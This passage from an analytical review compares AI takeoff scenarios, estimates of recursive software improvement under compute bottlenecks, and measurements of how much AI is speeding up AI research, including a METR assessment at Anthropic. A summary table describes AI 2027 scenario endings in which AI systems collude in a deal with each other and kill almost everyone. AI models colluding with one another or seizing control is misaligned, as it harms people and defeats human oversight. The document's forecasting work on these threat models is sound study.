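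We can't infer from faster research how quickly armed forces can absorb the results. Hacking is a partial exception, because it doesn't require rebuilding factories first. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and shown that AI models were now of strategic importance to governments. It is still unclear whether a state could use this kind of hacking to gain control over a nuclear-armed rival.

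### AI 2040: slowing down by agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a takeoff that the AI Futures Project would prefer to the one it predicted. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, by ten years. They agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance. They use the delay to learn how to make AI safe and to spread its power more widely.

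This takeoff is slow only compared with *AI 2027*. By the mid-2030s, just 8% of Americans do paid work, a far bigger upheaval than Narayanan and Kapoor expect by then. AI continues to transform the economy, but neither government lets it improve itself as fast as it could.

Slowing research also makes a short lead less valuable. If research ran at twice the normal pace, OpenBrain's two-month lead would equal four months of normal research rather than years. As long as both sides kept to the agreement, neither would have much reason to fear that the other was about to leap ahead.

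The danger would be that one country cheats. If both were working at twice the human pace and one secretly sped up to twenty times, it would gain eighteen months of progress on its rival every month, so inspectors would have to catch it within a few months at most. But it would need a lot of hidden compute to reach that speed. A secret project with 100,000 AI chips might gain little while both countries openly run far more. If the world had instead dismantled its chip industry, the same project could be the most powerful one left.

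The plan in *AI 2040* depends on inspection, and it requires more trust in verification than *AI 2027*, Aschenbrenner or Amodei expects at the start. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, neither government trusts inspection. Aschenbrenner rejects an early treaty because of the risk of cheating. Amodei supports talks with China but would keep the export controls.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the plan is plausible enough to aim for. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it a "wish list". The last row of the table is therefore a goal, while most of the others are forecasts or possibilities their authors wanted to explore.

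| Scenario or author | Takeoff assumption | Military step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | About a year from automated research to superintelligence | AI speeds up weapons research; hacking and drones may matter sooner | A secure American lead, then a deal on American terms |
| *AI 2027*, race | 9 months from superhuman coder to superintelligence | AI-run factories arm both countries | The AIs make a deal with each other and kill almost everyone |
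| *AI 2027*, slowdown | 13 months, including a slowdown | The United States pools its compute; both countries arm | A treaty between the AIs, then a coup in China |
| Amodei, 2024 | Decades of progress in 5–10 years | Democracies withhold chips and build superior forces | Rivals accept the coalition's offer |
| Amodei, 2026 | AI increasingly builds AI; he wants speed limits | A lead of a few years may be overwhelming | A dominant coalition that also seeks talks with China |
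| Intelligence Rising | The game's designers set it | The losing bloc often attacks before the leader can deploy | Often several winners, sometimes war |
| RAND's eight scenarios | Varies, along with who develops AGI | Varies | Includes American dominance, a second cold war and a halt |
| CFG | Fast or gradual | An all-out arms race only if AI automates research | Ten endings |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | Not covered | No military forecast |
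| Erdil | AI does all remote work by about 2045, then explosive growth | Capacity to build matters most (implied) | No military forecast |
| Ding | Decades for AI to spread | Armed forces draw on an economy that uses AI widely | Favours the country that spreads AI best |
| *AI 2040* | Governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 | Inspections stop either side from racing ahead | Neither side gains a decisive advantage |

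## Can software improve that fast without more computing power?

*AI 2027* assumes that AI can get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year without extra chips. Erdil doubts this because researchers need computing power as well as ideas. Improvements also get harder to find as research goes on. Economists and AI researchers have estimated the size of both problems, but their estimates are too rough to rule out either a one-year takeoff or one that stalls.

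### When progress feeds on itself

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the usual model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It assumes that AI already does all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last.

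In their example, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the work rises by only half each time, from two papers to three and then four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Mathematically, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, though in reality it would reach a physical limit first.

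The parameter r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. If r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much work as the last but has twice as many researchers to do it, so the pace stays constant. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month, a pace that Eth and Davidson use as an example. (They put the actual pace in 2025 at about six months.)

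| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 31 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 3.5 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 2.8 months |
| 4 | 41% shorter | 2.3 months |

Even at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. A takeoff that eventually fizzles out could still be fast enough at the start to matter to a rival a few months behind.

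### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort has grown. Epoch AI did this for image recognition and got 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Eth and Davidson think these figures miss a lot, because better prompting and fine-tuning add to the gains from better training, and new software can do things that older software couldn't do at all. They assume each of these two factors could up to double r, which takes their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more chips every year. These adjustments are guesses, and they matter as much as the measurements. In the table, the range from 0.5 to 2 runs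 from two and a half years to less than three months.

*AI 2027*'s figures imply an r of about 4. The scenario also holds chips fixed, so it should be compared with the lower range, and 4 is twice the top of that range.

Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do. Like Aschenbrenner, they expect plenty of room for improvement before then, since the first AI to automate research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses by adulthood.

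Training could also slow progress, since the most powerful models take months to train. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could use a factor of three to shorten its training runs and the remaining factor of ten to build a more powerful model. Eth and Davidson conclude that training times would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. But a delay of a few months is a serious problem for a forecast in which the whole takeoff lasts a year.

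### Newer models

In this model, enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of a leading AI researcher. The paper distinguishes efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of compute) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do). An intelligence explosion needs high returns on both. Research is held up by any tasks that people still have to do, however efficient the AI is, and as AI takes on more tasks with the same chips, each task gets less compute.

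Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on efficiency at only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns were high enough for a takeoff in 49% of his simulations. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency is improving, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so 49% probably overstates the chance of a takeoff with a fixed supply of chips.

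In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%, but that figure has been rising.

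Researchers at Google DeepMind are less worried about ideas getting harder to find. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues think this growing need for researchers may slow progress only slightly, because a company could start 20 times as many AI researchers within hours or weeks. That is a good argument for a large initial speed-up, but it doesn't show that r is above 1, because AI that makes decades of progress in a year also uses up decades' worth of easy ideas.

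Genewein and colleagues add that AI researchers would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, but they leave open whether self-improvement would fizzle out or accelerate. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), strengthening the feedback from AI to AI research shortens the gap between AGI and superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months. These numbers are illustrative and don't indicate which case is more likely.

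### Can thinking replace chips?

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Bakers and ovens are complements, because a bakery with one oven soon gains nothing by hiring more bakers. The compute bottleneck is serious if AI researchers and chips are also complements.

The standard way to express this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

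Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the speed of research, K is compute and L is the amount of thinking that people and AI put in. All three equal 1 at the start. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L, so with compute fixed, a hundred times as much thinking makes research ten times as fast. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and research with fixed compute can never exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its starting speed.

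Epoch AI used this function to argue against a software explosion. It cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing and argued that, with a value like that, an explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient. Davidson quotes the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and calculates that such a value would limit research to about six times its current speed, however many AI researchers were added. Estimates from across the economy imply limits of between 2 and 100 times the current speed.

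The limit is extremely sensitive to σ. By the same formula, a σ of about 0.82 gives a limit of 25 times, and *AI 2027*'s final multiplier of 2,000 needs a σ of at least 0.92. Researchers would have to measure σ to within a few hundredths to distinguish these two cases.

Progress can also fade without a limit of this kind. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the case where σ is 1 but compute accounts for about two-thirds of research output. Doubling researchers on fixed chips then counts as only a third of a doubling in research. That cuts the effective r to about a third of its value, leaving the post's estimate below 1.

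### What AI companies' choices show

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research directly, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of compute fell sharply relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, compute was probably replacing labour.

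The first version of the model uses the total amount of compute for research. It gives a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and labour are strong substitutes and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an explosion.

The second version is based on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The result is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

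The two versions disagree because AI models grew so quickly that a full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though a unit of compute became much cheaper. Companies shifted their spending towards compute over the same period. If the price that matters is per unit, they seem to have been replacing researchers with compute as it got cheaper. If it is the price per experiment, they seem to have spent more because they couldn't do the research without it.

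The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of full-sized experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices. When they use a different method, it falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes the inputs complements. They say the result remains qualitatively similar, but the estimate has fallen below 1, the threshold their argument depends on.

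Whether σ is below 1 matters less for the scenarios than for the theory. Whitfill and Wu ask whether progress could accelerate without limit, and a σ below 1 almost rules that out. *AI 2027* requires only a very large speed-up for a few months. With equal weights on compute and labour, a σ of 0.89 would still allow research to go roughly 300 times faster.

### Do bottlenecks bind late?

Davidson thinks estimates from manufacturing are a weak guide to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas a takeoff would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. And better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need, whereas good ideas from a factory's staff don't make its machines cheaper to run.

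Epoch's side can reply that researchers need experiments close to full size, which grow along with the models. Davidson answers that such experiments have become much scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If researchers needed them, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero, because the many researchers who joined the field couldn't then have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.8, because they could then have made up for some of the shortage.

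Davidson's own guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. He concludes that bottlenecks would probably have little effect early in a takeoff but could slow it a lot later on. Working through the formula bears this out only partly:

| Thinking, compared with the start | Research speed if σ is 1 | Research speed if σ is 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times |
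| 100,000 times | 316 times | 20 times |

The bottleneck hardly matters at first, but once AI has multiplied the amount of thinking by 1,000, the bottleneck makes research two-thirds slower than it would otherwise be. *AI 2027* reaches that stage with its superhuman AI researcher, which provides 30 times as many researchers working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that those two changes alone would make research 21 times as fast. The formula gives 30 if σ is 1 and 10 if σ is 0.83, so they seem to assume that chips are a fairly mild constraint.

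Davidson's best argument is that a low limit on the speed-up seems implausible because AI researchers could get more out of each chip in many ways, such as the smaller and better-chosen experiments that Aschenbrenner describes. He thinks an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would probably speed up progress at least tenfold. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers and partly on Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight people, so it isn't independent support for *AI 2027*.

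Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion at 10–40%, though he stresses that this figure is very tentative. He defines a software explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective compute within a year, without new hardware. Aschenbrenner expects the same gain from a tenfold speed-up. So although Davidson generally favours the idea of a software explosion, he considers the central forecast of *Situational Awareness* less likely than not, at least if the gain has to come from software alone.

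### How much past progress depended on bigger computers

Most estimates of r rely on data from a period when developers had more compute every year. An earlier study found that training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where those gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

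They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If that trend continued up to the compute available in 2023, switching to Transformers would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of it came from the Transformer and from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The benefits of both depend on scale, so the researchers conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

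Some past software gains appeared only because computers got bigger, which is a problem for estimates of r that credit all of those gains to researchers. Eth and Davidson lowered their range for this reason. But software could still improve on a fixed set of chips. If researchers had still been using LSTMs on 2023's computers when they invented the Transformer, they would have got the whole 350-fold gain without any new chips. A takeoff would start with an enormous amount of compute, and nobody knows how many similar improvements remain to be found at that scale.

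Ideas that work only at large scale could be harder to discover, because they may look unimpressive in small experiments. That weakens Aschenbrenner's answer to the compute bottleneck, which relies on researchers testing ideas on small models. But the evidence is limited. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and they left out everything developers have invented since 2023, including most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning.

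The post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests experiments that would test more directly whether computing power is a bottleneck, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. AI companies could run these experiments now.

### What a limit of 25 would do to takeoff

Capping the multiplier in *AI 2027* can show how much the dispute matters. This calculation, which isn't in the scenario, keeps its estimates of how long humans alone would take to close each gap (4, 19 and 95 years). With a cap of 25, the first gap still takes 0.4 years, the second takes 19 ÷ 25 = 0.76 years, and the third takes 95 ÷ 25 = 3.8 years.

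| Highest possible multiplier | σ that would give this limit | First gap (years) | Second gap (years) | Third gap (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| 250 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 (*AI 2027*) | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

If AI can make research at most 25 times faster, takeoff takes about five years instead of about one. A limit of 250 times barely changes the timeline. The takeoff in *AI 2027* therefore requires research to go well over 25 times faster, but it doesn't depend on the scenario's most extreme multiplier.

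Five years is too long in one respect, because companies would keep buying chips. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If research compute grew at the same rate and the limit rose in proportion, the whole takeoff would last roughly two years, though the extra chips would help less if experiments had to grow just as fast. A takeoff sped up by new chips would no longer be software-only, and it would depend on who could get them.

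The limit matters even more for the value of a short lead. In *AI 2027*'s model, the third gap takes about two months, so a rival two months behind would just be starting it when the leader reached superintelligence, with 95 human-only years of research still to do. With a limit of 25, two months of progress equal only about four human-only years, so the rival would have finished almost all of the third gap by then. It would also have had several more years to steal models, copy ideas and prepare its defences.

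But a compute bottleneck makes a lead in chips more valuable. Once compute limits the pace of research, a project with five times as many chips works five times as fast for as long as it has them. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute after the Americans pool theirs. So if the critics are right about the bottleneck, a few months' head start matters less than *AI 2027* suggests, while export controls and the ability to build data centres matter more.

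### The other bottleneck

Scott Alexander separates this dispute from the one over how fast the wider economy could use what AI invents. Evidence about one doesn't settle the other, since even an r of 3 wouldn't make shipyards build ships any faster.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes how AI could speed up its own progress in three ways, through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. AI that had used up the easy software improvements could still design better chips, but someone would have to manufacture them.

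Progress could also be fast but narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might become much better at the tasks involved in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. A company could then have a very high progress multiplier even though its AI was of little use for designing weapons.

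## Is AI already speeding up AI research? Measurements and revised forecasts

In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up research well before it can do all the coding. When the scenario came out, nobody had reliably measured such a speed-up, so its date for the superhuman coder depended on assumed speed-ups and on the shape of the forecast curve. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticised both in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

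The curve extrapolates time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of the coding tasks it can finish with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In many of the forecast's simulations, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many take only 50 months in total, so AI can handle tasks of any length within about four years, however short its horizon is at the start. Getting from 15-minute tasks to tasks that take a month of work would take 31 months. Starting from one-second tasks, which are about a thousand times shorter, would add just 12 months. titotal found that the forecast therefore hardly depended on its starting point. The curve also fitted the data on older models badly.

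The other objection was to the formula the forecast used to estimate the speed-ups between 2025 and full automation. Applied to earlier years, the formula implied that AI had already sped up research more than the group believed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland conceded some mistakes and unclear explanations and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They denied that the corrections overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also still expected the curve to steepen. The AI Futures Project later argued that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the trend must at some point go to infinity. That is a fair argument that the curve will steepen at some point, but it doesn't show that the steepening has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

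Both objections are about the timeline. The takeoff forecast starts at the superhuman coder, so it doesn't use the curve or the speed-ups before that point. But those speed-ups are the start of the feedback loop that a takeoff depends on, and the only part anyone can measure yet.

### The December 2025 model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its timeline and takeoff forecasts with a single three-stage model. The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. This is less demanding than a superhuman coder, which must also be very fast and cheap to copy. The second stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, and the third ends with superintelligence.

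The first stage still relies on time horizons. In the second, the pace depends mainly on how good the AI's research taste is when it masters coding and how quickly that taste improves. More coding ability helps less and less, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better taste can still keep progress going at that point because it gets more out of each experiment.

With Lifland's estimates, the new model forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. In the five-year case, the forecast date for a superhuman coder under median settings moves from January 2027 to December 2031.

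| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

The two-year item largely confirms titotal's second objection. The old model left out diminishing returns at this stage, and a bug inflated the speed-ups from AI that was better than today's but not yet a superhuman coder.

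Takeoff is also slower in the new model. In its median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the one before, whereas in *AI 2027*'s model it took about 30% less time. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. The group's central forecast had been a one-year takeoff. Lifland's version of the new model gave a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because AI might also speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out.

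Early arrival and fast takeoff go together in this model. The feedback loop is at least as strong as *AI 2027*'s in 17% of all simulations, and in about 35% of those in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right, because he thought a later takeoff might be extremely fast with so much compute accumulated by then.

### Shorter again in 2026

The group soon reversed part of the delay. In its first update of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of the five and a half they had assumed. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. This shortened his forecast by about one and a half doublings,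 or about six months at the new pace.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's (2026) *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. At that rate, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, preliminary data had raised the figure to about 75%.

The August forecast hardly moved, but the method improved. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would let a company do without its engineers. They added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up coding. The second method assumes that the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 keeps doubling. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5, so the next three doublings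 make them 2, 3 and 5 times as fast. This method is closer to what a takeoff forecast needs, provided someone can measure the speed-up.

### Trials and surveys

Measuring how much AI speeds up developers has turned out to be hard. METR's first randomised trial, in early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR tried again with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

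In the new data, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Neither result is clearly different from zero. METR thinks that AI probably sped these developers up and that the effect could be much larger for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment.

Surveys give higher estimates. In one that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own productivity in the first trial. Similar doubts apply to AI companies' surveys of their employees. When Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had made staff about four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees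 4x more productive* asked exactly what employees had been asked and how long they had spent answering.

The volume of code is no better a measure. In a July note, METR (2026) listed several ways it could mislead. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same job, and much of its code is low-stakes work that nobody would have bothered with before.

A newer trial avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a program that fine-tunes AI models run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial was a pilot with one easily scored task, but it was a randomised comparison on real AI research work. It shows a large gain from one model to a later one, on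 top of whatever the older model already provided.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is by far the best evidence so far of how fast a whole company is progressing, which none of the above shows. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI usage for the work.

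METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

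Other reasonable ways of analysing the same index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer works once unreleased internal models are included. A rival government that sees only the public models could therefore miss the start of a takeoff.

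### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

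The public can examine the index scores but has to take the 80% figure largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and said this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

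The main challenge so far to METR's 80% figure concerns compute used for research rather than for training the final models. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and compute grow at the same rate, labour accounts for 55% of the progress, so AI's share is 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

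This matters little for a forecast of what Anthropic will do next year, because the company can keep adding chips, but it matters a lot for a software-only takeoff, in which the number of chips is fixed.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI automating the research.

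In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less definite in the version it showed METR. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it considered a、higher factor plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

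In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic therefore accepts that AI will soon have doubled the company's pace, but hasn't said that this has already happened.

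### Why twice as fast is more than a multiplier of 2

METR's factor of two covers all progress, including what comes from bigger training runs. *AI 2027*'s progress multiplier covers only algorithms. If algorithms account for a share s of normal progress and AI multiplies that part by m, then:

overall speed-up = (1 − s) + s × m

For the overall pace of AI progress to double, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of m = 1 + 1/s, where s is the share of progress that comes from algorithms. That factor is 2.5 if algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, 3 if they account for half, and 4 if they account for a third. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3. *AI 2027* equates 4 times the algorithmic progress with about twice the overall progress, which fits a share of a third better than the half it states elsewhere.

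The speed-up in researchers' work has to be larger still, because they also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra also allows for a smaller algorithmic gain, which gives a range of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because a company moving at double speed uses up the easy ideas twice as fast and needs more and more help to keep going. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12, which is close to her figure, but METR's trials are a reason not to rely on that agreement. A tenfold speed-up here is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

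METR's figure in its July note is much lower. It guesses that research and development would double in speed when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. The two estimates are easier to reconcile than they look, because in the formula Tadepalli uses, 3.5 times the labour doubles the pace of software research, but doubling *overall* progress takes five to seven times the labour, before any allowance for new ideas getting harder to find.

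### Ahead of *AI 2027*, or behind it

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This assumes that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the doubling in proportional terms (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They conclude that the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

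A rough conversion of the story's multipliers, using the formula above, gives a smaller lead.

| Date in *AI 2027* | Algorithmic multiplier | Overall, if algorithms are half of progress | Overall, if they are a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 | 4 |

If algorithms are a third of progress, the story reaches a speed-up of 1.7 in January 2027, about three months after METR's assessment, so Anthropic is ahead of the story. If they are half, and the multiplier rises steadily during 2026, the story reaches that level around October 2026, and Anthropic is on schedule. Accounting for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which this conversion leaves out, would put Anthropic further ahead. If Tadepalli is right about AI's share, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.4, and Anthropic is a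 few months behind the story.

The company is therefore within about half a year of the schedule on any of these assumptions, which is close for a scenario written in early 2025. But so far the speed-up adds little to the value of a short lead. In *AI 2027*, short leads are worth decades of research progress because AI makes research hundreds of times faster.

### The November forecast

METR's report surprised the AI Futures Project. Three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-fold or greater speed-up by November 2026 was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, which was the most aggressive. He had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. After the report, every forecaster in the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at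 virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues reached these dates by several routes.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
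| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the old model's simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

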